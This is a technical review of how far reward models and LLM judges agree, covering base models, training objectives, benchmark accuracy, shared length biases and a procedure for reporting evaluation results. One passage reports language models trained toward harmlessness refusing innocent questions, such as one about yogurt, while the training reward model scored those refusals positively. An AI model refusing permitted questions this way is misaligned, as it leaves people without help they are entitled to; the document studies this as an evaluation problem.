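This comparison alone can't isolate the base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and the ten also differ in training method. But the same pattern appears in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B by giving each word the score

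½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is the probability of the word as Gemma's answer and q its probability as Llama's. The difference in logs shows which model favours the word, and the weight ½(p + q) keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" came second from the bottom, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

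The researchers then trained their own reward models from the chat versions of these two small models. They used the Bradley-Terry loss, the same settings and the same data for both. The sets of preference pairs were:

- about 77,000 from Skywork's collection
- 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from Unified-Feedback.

With the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The source of the data had little effect on the gap, but more data reduced it, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it. A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after 106,000 pairs.

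The researchers fixed the random seeds and reported one run per setting, so chance could account for some of the differences between dataset sizes. One-word answers also differ greatly from what reward models usually score. Even so, the experiment shows that a comparison between objectives is easy to misread. If one developer trained a regression model from Gemma and another trained a contrastive model from Llama, the second model might prefer "freedom" to "love" for reasons unrelated to the loss. In an earlier study of the same ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked words.

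Christian and colleagues also compared each model's ranking of words at different stages of training. On the Skywork data, the Kendall's tau between the ranking after 4,000 of 9,578 steps and the final ranking was about 0.75 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, this means the final model ordered about one pair of words in eight differently than it had at step 4,000. Stopping one model earlier than another can therefore noticeably lower the correlation between them, even with the same base model, data and loss.

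### Base models and accuracy

The base model also has a large effect on benchmark scores. Ahrabian and colleagues grouped 40 base models by size and found that the best in each group scored 3 to 14 percentage points higher on RewardBench than the Llama model most developers would choose. The gap was largest under the Bradley-Terry loss, where Gemma-2-2b-it scored 69.9 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 55.6. Those two models must order at least 14% of pairs differently, averaged over the four categories, so Kendall's tau between them is at most 0.71.

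Reward models can perform very differently even when they derive from the same pretrained model. Ahrabian and colleagues trained regression reward models from several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The one trained from the original pretrained model scored 72.9, the one from Meta's chat version scored 83.2, and the one from a version that the research institute Ai2 had fine-tuned on example conversations scored 84.2. Starting from a version with two further stages of Ai2's training lowered the score to 80.2. They report no repeat runs, so the smaller differences could be noise, but the gain of about 11 points over the original model is much larger than the effect of changing the seed in the other experiments.

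### How large an effect of the objective would have to be

These figures give a rough threshold for differences in accuracy. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. A gap of two standard deviations, about 2.8s, would be unusual if the objective had no effect. For the base models, the scores of the 21 models in Ahrabian and colleagues' largest size group can provide an estimate of s.

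| What varies besides the objective | Standard deviation of accuracy | Gap needed between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.3 to 1.2 points | 0.8 to 3.4 points |
| Base model, with regression | 4.5 points | 13 points |
| Base model, with Bradley-Terry | 6.0 points | 17 points |

At 70 billion parameters, NVIDIA's best regression and contrastive models differed by 0.3 points, well below any of these thresholds. The plain Bradley-Terry model trailed by 1.5 points, which is within the range for seeds and could be noise, although seeds may matter less for a model of that size. Results for single categories need more caution. With a standard deviation of 7.2 points, as in the unstable category of RewardBench 2, even a 20-point gap between two runs would be only borderline evidence of a real difference.

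The 13-point advantage for regression among smaller models is an average over 40 base models, so random seeds cannot explain it. Poor contrastive training remains the more likely cause.

For rankings, the best available baseline is the best-of-16 result. If scores are roughly normal, it implies a within-prompt correlation of about 0.8 or less between contrastive models that differ only in their seeds. If a regression model and a contrastive model come from separate pretraining runs, the objective is a likely cause of their disagreement only when their correlation is clearly lower than that. However, the T5 models were small and only about 70% accurate on preferences, and larger reward models may agree more closely. If they do, a correlation of 0.8 between a regression model and a contrastive model could already indicate an effect of the objective.

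When the base model is the same, smaller effects can be detected with more runs. Training each objective with five seeds and comparing the averages would lower the upper threshold for seeds from 3.4 points to about 1.5.

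## Comparisons of publicly released reward models

Anyone can compare publicly released reward models by scoring the same responses with each model and correlating the scores. This takes far less compute than training new models, but published studies rarely compare a regression model with a contrastive one. The most direct comparison of both types uses two small models that the researchers trained themselves.

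### Two reward models for programming answers

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, trained a regression reward model with squared error and a contrastive one with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both started from the same 125-million-parameter GPT Neo language model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. They scored the same generated answers with both reward models and calculated Spearman correlations separately for each language model that had produced the answers. They describe the reward models as showing "minimal correlation amongst themselves".

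The result supports the claim that the two kinds of model correlate weakly, but the loss is only one of several possible causes. The labels also differed, although both sets came from users' votes. For regression, the researchers divided an answer's votes by the number of answers to the question, clipped outliers and rescaled the result. For the contrastive model, they added one to the votes, took the base-2 logarithm, rounded it up, and added a point if the answer was accepted. If an accepted answer has 5 votes and another answer to the same question has 7, the accepted answer gets the higher contrastive label (4 against 3) but the lower regression target.

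Generated answers also made up much of the training data. The researchers produced 6,872 of them for questions that had only one human answer. The contrastive dataset also contained 1,804 comparisons between existing answers. If each generated answer formed one pair, about four fifths of the comparisons were between a human answer and a generated one. The regression targets for generated answers were random numbers around −0.5, unrelated to the answers' quality. Both models could therefore reach their high validation accuracies, 93% and 95%, largely by recognising machine-written text.

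The correlation test used only machine-written answers, which restricts the range of scores, as described earlier. If the two models' scores correlated at 0.8 across human and machine-written answers together, and the machine-written answers had a fifth of the full spread, the range-restriction formula would give a correlation of about 0.26 among the machine-written answers alone.

The average scores show more agreement:

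| Source of the answers | Regression, mean | Contrastive, mean | Regression, best of ten | Contrastive, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Neo 125M | −0.15 | −1.01 | 0.27 | 2.65 |
| GPT Neo 125M, fine-tuned | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 2.86 |
| GPT Neo 125M, after reinforcement learning | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 2.82 |
| GPT Neo 2.7B | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3.66 |

Both reward models ranked the four language models in the same order by mean score, although the contrastive scores barely separated the second from the third. The reinforcement learning used only the regression model as its reward, but it raised the contrastive score by about 0.4 standard deviations as well as the regression score by about 0.7, which suggests that the two scores have something in common. For the best of ten answers to each question, however, the regression model favoured the fine-tuned small model and the contrastive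 model favoured the 2.7-billion-parameter one.

The contrastive model also failed as a training reward, as the language model trained against it began to produce repetitive, incoherent text. The contrastive scores had a standard deviation about ten times that of the regression scores, and this difference in scale may have destabilised training even if the contrastive model ranked responses well.

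The experiment included only one model of each kind, so it has no baseline for how well two regression models of this size would agree. It shows that the scores of a regression model and a contrastive model trained from the same starting network can correlate very weakly, but not that the difference in loss was the reason.

### ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward

Among larger models, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B are convenient to compare because both have 8 billion parameters and a Llama base. However, ArmoRM combines regression and contrastive objectives, so it is an imperfect example of a regression model. We found no figure for the correlation between the two models' scores on ordinary responses, or between those of a Nemotron regression model and Skywork-Reward, so the available evidence is less direct.

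ArmoRM and the Llama-based Skywork model have similar accuracy on benchmarks. In two tables of results from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), ArmoRM averages 0.567 and 0.599 over five scores, and the Llama-based Skywork model averages 0.566 and 0.602. Skywork's Gemma-based model averages 0.547 in both, so the Llama-based model's averages are closer to ArmoRM's than to those of the other Skywork model. However, models with equal averages can still rank individual responses differently.

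Nadaf's accuracy figures allow a tighter estimate of agreement on easy cases. On a curated set of diagnostic pairs, Skywork-Reward was right 93.5% of the time and ArmoRM 94.2%. The two models therefore disagreed on at most 12.3% of the pairs, so Kendall's tau was at least 0.75. The pairs were meant to have clear answers, so agreement could be much lower on pairs with less clear answers.

Most of Nadaf's preprint, which covers only Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, is about how the two models compute their scores. Both models compute their hidden state in 32 layers. Nadaf applied the final scoring weights to the hidden state after each layer, as if the network had stopped there, and measured the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. In Skywork-Reward, the gap typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier,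 at 64% to 78% of the way through on average, depending on the type of pair, and the depth varied more from pair to pair.

Nadaf also found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 between the two models' curves across the layers, using one representative pair each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. These correlations measure how similar the curves' shapes are, not whether the models' final scores agree. Any two curves that rise towards the end will correlate well. For example, a gap that grows in proportion to depth and one that grows with the fifth power of depth have a correlation of 0.82, although the first reaches half its final size at 50% of the depth and the second at 87%.

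The two models differed more in which components contributed to the gap. For each type of pair, Nadaf listed the ten components that most often made the largest contributions. Any two lists shared nine or ten components in Skywork-Reward, but only six to eight in ArmoRM. Nadaf suggests that ArmoRM's separate outputs lead it to use different parts of the network for different qualities.

That explanation is plausible, but a component that makes a large contribution doesn't necessarily have a large causal effect. Nadaf measured causal effects by swapping a component's activity between the preferred and rejected responses and recording the change in score. Across components, the average rank correlation between effect size and contribution size was −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM. The analysis also took a plain average of ArmoRM's 19 outputs, without the gate that normally weights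 them, so the ArmoRM results describe a somewhat different scorer from the one people download.

The scores may diverge because the models respond differently to style. In Nadaf's tests for bias, Skywork-Reward gave lower scores to responses with confident wording or heavy formatting, while ArmoRM gave them higher scores. Each result rests on only two pairs of responses, so this explanation still needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

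### Ten models ranking every token

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) directly correlates scores from ten released models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The paper calculates Kendall's tau between the rankings of each pair of models. These are within-prompt correlations because all the answers respond to one prompt.

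All 45 correlations were positive but varied substantially. In a second test, the models ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors vote on which of two items ranks higher. The average tau between models was 0.55, so two models typically ordered between a fifth and a quarter of item pairs differently. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, while ArmoRM gave its highest score to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

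The models agreed much less with the website's visitors, at an average tau of 0.29. If each model's departures from the human ranking were independent, two such models would have a tau of about 0.08 (0.29 × 0.29) with each other. The models' rankings must therefore have something in common that the human ranking lacks. This may come partly from the question, since visitors saw pictures and weren't asked what was "greatest", and partly from a common bias. In the single-token test, most of the models gave higher scores to more frequent words. For eight of the ten, this held even when the question was about the worst thing ever and the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.

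#### What predicted agreement

To explain the variation, Christian and colleagues tested whether four kinds of similarity predicted the correlations:

- whether two models had the same base model
- whether they had the same developer
- how close they were in size
- how close they were in rank on the RewardBench leaderboard.

Each factor predicted agreement on its own, but when they were combined, closeness in rank mattered far more than the other factors. The final regression kept rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05) and explained 80% of the variance. The 27% given earlier for base model across these ten models presumably refers to base model alone.

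The importance of rank is hard to interpret because rank overlaps with the other factors. The three highest-ranked models were all built on Gemma 2 27B, and the next three were all built on Llama 3.1 8B, so models close in rank usually have the same base model and size.

The method may also have favoured rank. The researchers measured closeness in rank as 1/(1 + difference in rank), which is 1 when a model is compared with itself and at most 0.5 for two different models. The other measures equal 1 for many pairs of different models. If the regression included each model's correlation with itself, which is always 1, rank would fit those cases best, and some of the 80% would come from these self-comparisons. The 45 pairs also aren't independent observations, since each model appears in nine of them.

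The training objective was not one of the four factors. At least two of the ten models, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and QRM-Llama3.1-8B, were trained with quantile regression, which predicts several points on a distribution of ratings instead of only the mean. Three others were Skywork models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and one was ArmoRM. Adding the objective as a factor would have revealed little about its effect, because both QRM models came from the same developer. If they had agreed unusually closely, the cause could have been quantile regression or anything else the developer did the same way for both.

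In a map of the models based on their correlations, those with the same base model, size or developer tended to lie closer together. QRM-Gemma-2-27B shares its base and size with two Skywork models, and QRM-Llama3.1-8B shares them with a third. If these pairs follow the pattern, a regression model and a contrastive model with the same base agree more closely than two models with different bases. That would be evidence against a large effect of the training objective, but it is inferred from the overall trend, not from the correlations for those particular pairs.

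#### What one-token answers can show

The average scores show how little the level of a contrastive score means. Skywork trained two versions of a reward model from the same Gemma base model. Over the tokens that all ten models share, the first version gave an average score of −30.4 and the second gave −9.3, a difference of 21 points for identical answers to the same question. The two quantile regression models also differ, with averages of 1.9 and 16.6, so a regression objective doesn't guarantee a common scale across released models.

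The correlations are harder to apply to ordinary use. Most tokens are fragments of words or code that nobody would give as an answer, and the order of two code fragments affects Kendall's tau as much as the order of "love" and "freedom". Reward models learn from whole responses, so their scores for such fragments depend on how each network extrapolates. For example, of two models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based one mostly to code fragments. Two models could disagree about these tokens and still agree on which of two essays is better.

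The correlation can also overstate how well the models agree on good answers. A vocabulary contains a few good answers and many terrible ones, so agreement about the terrible ones raises the correlation even if the models rank the good ones differently. The results depend little on the choice between "greatest" and "best" in the question, since each model ranked the answers in nearly the same order with either word.

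### Ten responses to the same prompt

The comparison closest to best-of-n sampling comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They wanted to know why responses generated under the guidance of one reward model sometimes gained little on another's scale. They had a Qwen3 language model write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and ranked each set with three reward models: UltraRM, which has 13 billion parameters, and two Skywork models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so the researchers counted how many of the 45 each two models ordered differently and averaged the counts over the prompts. The values of Kendall's tau below follow from those counts:

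| Compared with UltraRM | Pairs ordered differently | Share of the 45 pairs | Kendall's tau | Same best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-based | 13.95 | 31.0% | 0.38 | 35.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen-based | 18.13 | 40.3% | 0.19 | 19.7% |

UltraRM and the Qwen-based Skywork model picked the same best response only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for two models choosing at random. If the scores are roughly normal within each prompt, these values of tau correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.56 and 0.30. Both are clearly below the correlation of about 0.8 implied by Eisenstein and colleagues' results for contrastive models that differed only in their seeds.

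Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the models having learned from different sets of human preferences, so such numbers should not be read as the gap between regression and contrastive training. Their description suggests that all three models are contrastive, although it isn't conclusive for UltraRM. If they are, two models trained with the same kind of loss can disagree on 40% of pairs.

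The researchers did not compare the two Skywork models with each other, but their results imply that the models order at least 9.3% of pairs differently. UltraRM's disagreement rates with the two models differ by 9.3 percentage points, and only pairs that the Skywork models order differently can contribute to this gap, because on every other pair UltraRM agrees with both or disagrees with both. The tau between the Skywork models is therefore at most 0.81, even though they have the same developer.

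All ten responses to each prompt came from a single language model, which narrows the range of quality and lowers every correlation. The figures are therefore realistic for best-of-n sampling but aren't comparable with correlations measured on responses from a mixture of weak and strong chatbots. The EloEverything test had the opposite problem, because its items ranged from unconditional love to the Holocaust. The difference between its average tau of 0.55 and the values of 0.38 and 0.19 here doesn't show that the reward models in one group are more alike than those in the other.

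### What varies along with the objective

The descriptions in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias, show how much changes from one released model to another. The table adds NVIDIA's regression model and the details of ArmoRM given earlier:

| Reward model | Starting model | Training data | Use of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 80,000 preference pairs | Bradley-Terry loss |
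| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Skywork's pairs, with GPT-4o's estimates of how much better each winner is | Pairs weighted by those estimates |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | InternLM2-Chat-7B-SFT | More than 2.4 million pairs, from people and AI models | Training on pairs |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Mistral-7B | A mixture of three datasets | An objective adapted for reasoning |
| ArmoRM | An 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 reward model | Ratings from eight datasets, then preference pairs | Regression outputs, with a contrastive gate |
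| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | A 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model | HelpSteer2 ratings | Squared error |

No two of these models differ only in their objective. Skywork-Reward and INF-ORM are the closest match because they were trained on the same preference pairs, but both learned from comparisons, and INF-ORM has almost nine times as many parameters. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Skywork-Reward differ in everything listed in the table. They also differ in their prompts, in the people or models that supplied the labels, and in the developers' choices about how long to train and which saved version to release.

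Some of these differences could raise the correlation. ArmoRM labelled most of the first Skywork models' training pairs, so a high correlation between ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward could mean that Skywork-Reward partly learned to imitate ArmoRM. The study of social bias similarly notes that shared data could explain the patterns common to Skywork-Reward and INF-ORM.

Statistical adjustment only helps if the objective varies independently of everything else. Suppose that two regression models have a tau of 0.7 with each other and 0.5 with every contrastive model. If the regression models also share a developer and a dataset with each other but with none of the contrastive models, the extra 0.2 could come from any combination of the objective, the developer and the data. Scoring more responses would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. To separate these effects, researchers would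 need a contrastive model trained by that developer on that dataset, or regression models from several other developers and datasets. Incomplete documentation makes this harder, and Christian and colleagues note that developers often describe their training data and procedures too poorly for anyone to trace a model's behaviour to a particular choice.

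## What happens to conclusions when a learned reward is the evaluator

Two released reward models may pick the same best response out of ten only a fifth of the time. But evaluations are usually used to answer broader questions, such as which of two chatbots is better or whether a training method helped. The answers depend on average scores over hundreds or thousands of prompts, and the averages from two reward models can agree even when their individual scores don't. Whether they agree depends on the kind of errors the reward models make.

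### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose chatbot A gives a better response than chatbot B on 60% of prompts, and a scorer gets a random 20% of pairs wrong. A then wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the scorer's comparisons. A second scorer with the same error rate but independent mistakes disagrees with the first on 32% of pairs, yet A also wins about 56% of its comparisons. Random mistakes shrink A's lead but don't reverse it, so with enough prompts both scorers will rank A first.

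Suppose a third scorer is also right on 80% of pairs, but all its mistakes favour B because it gives longer answers higher scores and B's answers are longer. A then wins only 40% of the comparisons, so B ranks first, and adding more prompts only makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

A bias matters only if it affects the two chatbots differently. If A and B wrote equally long answers, a bias toward length would add about the same amount to both average scores and cancel out. A scorer can therefore be reliable for one comparison and misleading for another.

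### Refusals of harmless questions

In *Which Preferences to Train On?* by Lee, Cho and Park (2026), the choice of scorer reverses a finding. They trained a Llama-2-7B model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", and compared their method, MAESTRO, with several others. One reward model scored harmlessness and another helpfulness. Both were small GPT-2 networks trained on the corresponding halves of Anthropic's preference data. The researchers then rescored the same responses with different reward models that had not been used in training.

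When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the trained models refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out reward model gave them negative scores. Every method in the comparison had this problem. Someone with only the training reward model would have concluded that the models were becoming more harmless and missed that they were refusing innocent questions.

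A likely cause is that the harmlessness data consist largely of attempts to get harmful answers, so a refusal usually won the comparison. Testing the reward model only on a second dataset, BeaverTails, would not have revealed the problem, because the prompts there really are harmful and refusing is correct.

The comparison between methods changed less. MAESTRO still achieved the best trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness under the held-out scorers, on both datasets. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which trains a model to imitate responses labelled with the training scorers' own values, fell far behind. Lee and colleagues conclude that RiC had fitted those particular scorers. But on BeaverTails, even under the training scorers, RiC covered the smallest range of good trade-offs of the five methods they measured. The held-out scorers made its deficit look much worse but changed its rank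 little.

### Five judges with one rubric

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested how much the choice of scorer matters during training. Their scorers were general language models prompted to act as judges, unlike the reward models discussed so far, which have a trained scoring head. Each judge rated responses to medical questions against a rubric (a list of criteria for each question). The researchers used the ratings as rewards to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model. They changed only the judge, keeping the rubrics and training method fixed.

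They then tested the trained models on 3,931 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader:

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 |

Training helped with every judge, but the gain ranged from 3.9 to 8.2 points. How the method compares with Qwen3-4B, the developer's fine-tuned version of the model, which scored 30.8, also depends on the judge. A team that used Gemini would have reported that rubric training does worse than Qwen3-4B, and a team that used DeepSeek that it does clearly better.

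Some of this spread may be noise. The confidence intervals, about one point either way, account for the choice of test questions but not for the training seed. In a related experiment on 1,000 of the questions, the researchers trained on the average of two judges' ratings and left out the responses on which the judges disagreed most. Leaving out about 2% of responses lowered the score from 31.4 to 27.3, while leaving out about 5% raised it to 33.0. The judges themselves seem unlikely to have caused this fall and rise, so scores probably vary by several points between repeated runs.

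GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader, so the researchers had a model from another company, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade the same saved responses. They included a model trained with the larger GPT-4o and two trained with pairs of judges:

| Judge used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 36.35 | 35.45 | −0.90 |
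| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.68 | 32.18 | −2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |

The two graders order 18 of the 21 pairs of models the same way, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.71, and both rank the same model first. The gaps between models depend more on the grader. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, DeepSeek and GPT-4o score within 0.27 points of each other as training judges. With GLM, DeepSeek scores 4.68 points higher, which is more than the whole spread among the five original judges.

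The scores of the two models trained only with GPT judges fell the most when the grader changed. This looks like a systematic bias towards responses that GPT models rate highly, and averaging over nearly 4,000 questions did not remove it. The largest drop was for the model trained with GPT-4o, even though the original grader was a different model from the same company. Evaluating with a model closely related to the training scorer may therefore do little to make the evaluation independent.

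GLM could have its own biases, and comparing two graders doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The regrading also leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of each gain from training remains when the grader changes.

### Stable rankings and the choice of systems

The choice of reward mattered less in a robotics experiment by Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*. They studied world models, which predict what a robot's camera will see after each action, so that a control program can practise without a robot. They trained controllers inside seven world models on two tasks, pressing a bell and adjusting a bottle, with three kinds of reward:

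- a small network trained on simulated attempts at the tasks
- a general vision-language model that judged the predicted images
- the similarity between a predicted image and an image of the completed task.

This gave 42 controllers, all of which succeeded more often than the controller they started from. With every reward, the world model WoVR ranked first on the bell task and another world model, Ctrl-World, ranked first on the bottle task. Across both tasks, the Spearman correlations between the success rates under different rewards ranged from 0.71 to 0.96.

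These rewards only trained the controllers, and a separate physics simulator determined whether each attempt succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking of world models is fairly robust to the choice of training reward, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the learned rewards judged the results. The reported result for each combination also comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run.

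The correlations also depend on which systems they include. When Jin and colleagues added two reference controllers, one trained without reinforcement learning and one trained in the simulator itself, the range rose to between 0.85 and 0.98. This was partly automatic, because the scores of the reference controllers are the same whichever reward the others used. The published success rates also allow the opposite test, which is to remove the two leading world models and look at each task separately:

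| Spearman correlation between rewards | Bell task | Bottle task |
|---|---|---|
| All seven world models | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Without WoVR and Ctrl-World | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.00 to 0.40 |

On the bottle task, the rewards rank the same two world models highest, but their rankings of the other five barely match. With the vision-language reward, those five have success rates within 2.4 percentage points of each other. Even with 500 test attempts per controller, each rate would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so there may be no real order for the rankings to reflect.

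Narrow ranges of quality also make correlations between reward model benchmarks hard to compare. A correlation measured on reward models ranging from poor to excellent doesn't reliably show how well the benchmarks agree on a handful of leading models.

Rankings can also stay the same while effect sizes change. Training in the world model Cosmos-Predict-2.5 raised the success rate on the bell task by 23.6 points with the small network's reward and by 10.4 points with the vision-language model's. Both results support the claim that training helped, but they would lead to different decisions if the training were expensive.

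### Does benchmark accuracy certify an evaluator?

Developers often choose a scorer by its accuracy on a benchmark of labelled pairs. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this accuracy predicts what happens when a language model is optimised for the scores. They trained ten Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the "golden" standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations.

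For each combination they optimised a language model against the substitute and, separately, against the golden model. They measured success by the ratio

(golden score after optimising for the substitute − starting golden score) / (golden score after optimising for the golden model − starting golden score)

If the golden score rises from 1.0 to 3.0 with the golden model but only to 2.5 with the substitute, the ratio is 1.5/2, or 0.75. This means the substitute achieves three quarters of the improvement that the golden model does.

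Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this ratio more strongly for best-of-n sampling (Spearman 0.75, Kendall's tau 0.66) than for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm (Spearman 0.61, Kendall's tau 0.47). These tau values mean that ranking reward models by accuracy puts about 17% of pairs in the wrong order for best-of-n sampling and about 27% for PPO. Accuracy is useful for weeding out bad reward models, but it is a poor guide for choosing between two with similar scores.

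How well benchmark accuracy predicts results also depends on the kind of prompt. With best-of-n sampling, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts, while accuracy in each of the other four categories had a correlation of between 0.24 and 0.34 with those results. A good overall benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to a reward model's value for the particular prompts in an evaluation.

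Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a substitute's scores were simply the golden scores plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. They solved the equations numerically, but the result has a simple form. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, then

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

and the share of any rise in the substitute's score that is real, on average, is ρ².

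| Accuracy | Correlation with golden scores | Share of a rise that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

In the experiments, some substitutes departed from this pattern. With one golden model, the golden score hardly fell as best-of-n sampling drew more responses. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the substitutes, including some that were about as accurate as those in the first case. Random noise can't explain this decline, which suggests that the substitutes had systematic errors that stronger optimisation exploited. Accuracy doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones, but only random errors average out in an evaluation.

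The gold standard in this experiment was another reward model with the same base model and much the same training data. If all ten models overvalued long answers, that error would have been counted as correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduces the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, avoided this problem by training language models with different reward models and asking people to vote on the responses. This tests more directly whether a benchmark predicts something people care about, but it costs far more.

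### Shared biases

Agreement between scorers is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. In the rubric experiments, training with any of four judges from three companies made the model's answers longer. Before training, 4.2% of its responses reached 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16.3% with Gemini as the judge, 42.9% with GPT-4o-mini, 76.4% with DeepSeek and 97.0% with gpt-oss. Two of these judges could agree closely about which of two answers was better because both gave the longer one a higher score.

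Some of the extra length may have been useful, since rubrics reward complete answers. But when Liu, Harrington and colleagues penalised length while training with GPT-4o-mini, almost no responses reached 4,000 characters and the score rose from 29.6 to 31.4. Much of the length was evidently unnecessary, although the test may exaggerate this because it cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. That limit, which had nothing to do with the scorer, also reversed the conclusion about the model trained with gpt-oss. Under the limit, that model scored 20.8, worse than the untrained model's 26.6. In the main evaluation, which allowed 8,192 tokens, it scored 32.2 and beat the untrained model by 6.5 points.

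Shared biases are one reason why the scorer used in training shouldn't be the only one used to evaluate the result. Another is that training and best-of-n sampling both select responses with high scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake, even if all of the scorer's errors are random. In the noise model above, if a scorer is 75% accurate, the true gain is on average half the rise in its score.

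A second scorer with independent errors would not have this problem, because the responses were not selected for its errors. Its scores would show a gain of about 1 point on average. If the two scorers share some errors, the second will also overstate the gain, though by less. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues found that even averaging several reward models with different pretraining seeds did not stop the language model from filling its answers with lists.

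### A procedure for reporting results

The cases above suggest using learned rewards to compare two systems by giving both the same prompts and recording which response scores higher on each. Prompt offsets then cancel, and the win rate means the same thing for every scorer, whatever its scale. With more than two systems, the evaluator can rank the responses to each prompt instead. Both methods discard the size of each difference, so a dangerous answer counts the same as any other loss, and researchers should examine the lowest-scoring responses separately.

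Ranks also help distinguish disagreement about quality from differences in leniency. In four training runs with pairs of judges, Liu, Harrington and colleagues flagged 25% of 25,600 responses because the two ratings were too far apart. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. If one judge rates everything a point and a half higher, a filter like this will flag many responses that both judges would rank the same way.

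The evaluation needs at least two scorers, preferably one regression model and one contrastive model built on different base models. If both rank the same system first, the result is less likely to depend on one training method or on values inherited from one base model. Neither scorer should be a reward model used to train either system, or come from the same family as one. This can be hard to arrange because developers often reuse each other's data and label it with each other's models.

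A third scorer, with the same objective as one of the first two but a different base model and training data, provides a baseline for how much scorers disagree when they share an objective. Only disagreement beyond that baseline is evidence that the training objective affects the scores.

Finally, people should judge responses on which the scorers split. Imagine that two scorers compare chatbots A and B on 1,000 prompts:

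| | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Both scorers put A first | 420 |
| Both put B first | 280 |
| Only the regression model puts A first | 200 |
| Only the contrastive model puts A first | 100 |

A wins 62% of the time under the regression model and 52% under the contrastive model. If the scorers are right whenever they agree, the true figure lies between 42% and 72%. If people then judge a random 150 of the 300 disputed prompts and prefer A on 40% of them, the estimate becomes 42% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%.

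The labels on disputed prompts can't reveal mistakes that both scorers make, so people should also judge a sample of the prompts on which the scorers agree. Suppose they judge 50 prompts from each of the first two rows and reverse the scorers' choice on 10% of them. The estimate for A falls to 0.42 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 52.6%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points from sampling the labels. The chatbots are therefore too close to call, although A won comfortably on the regression model's scores alone.

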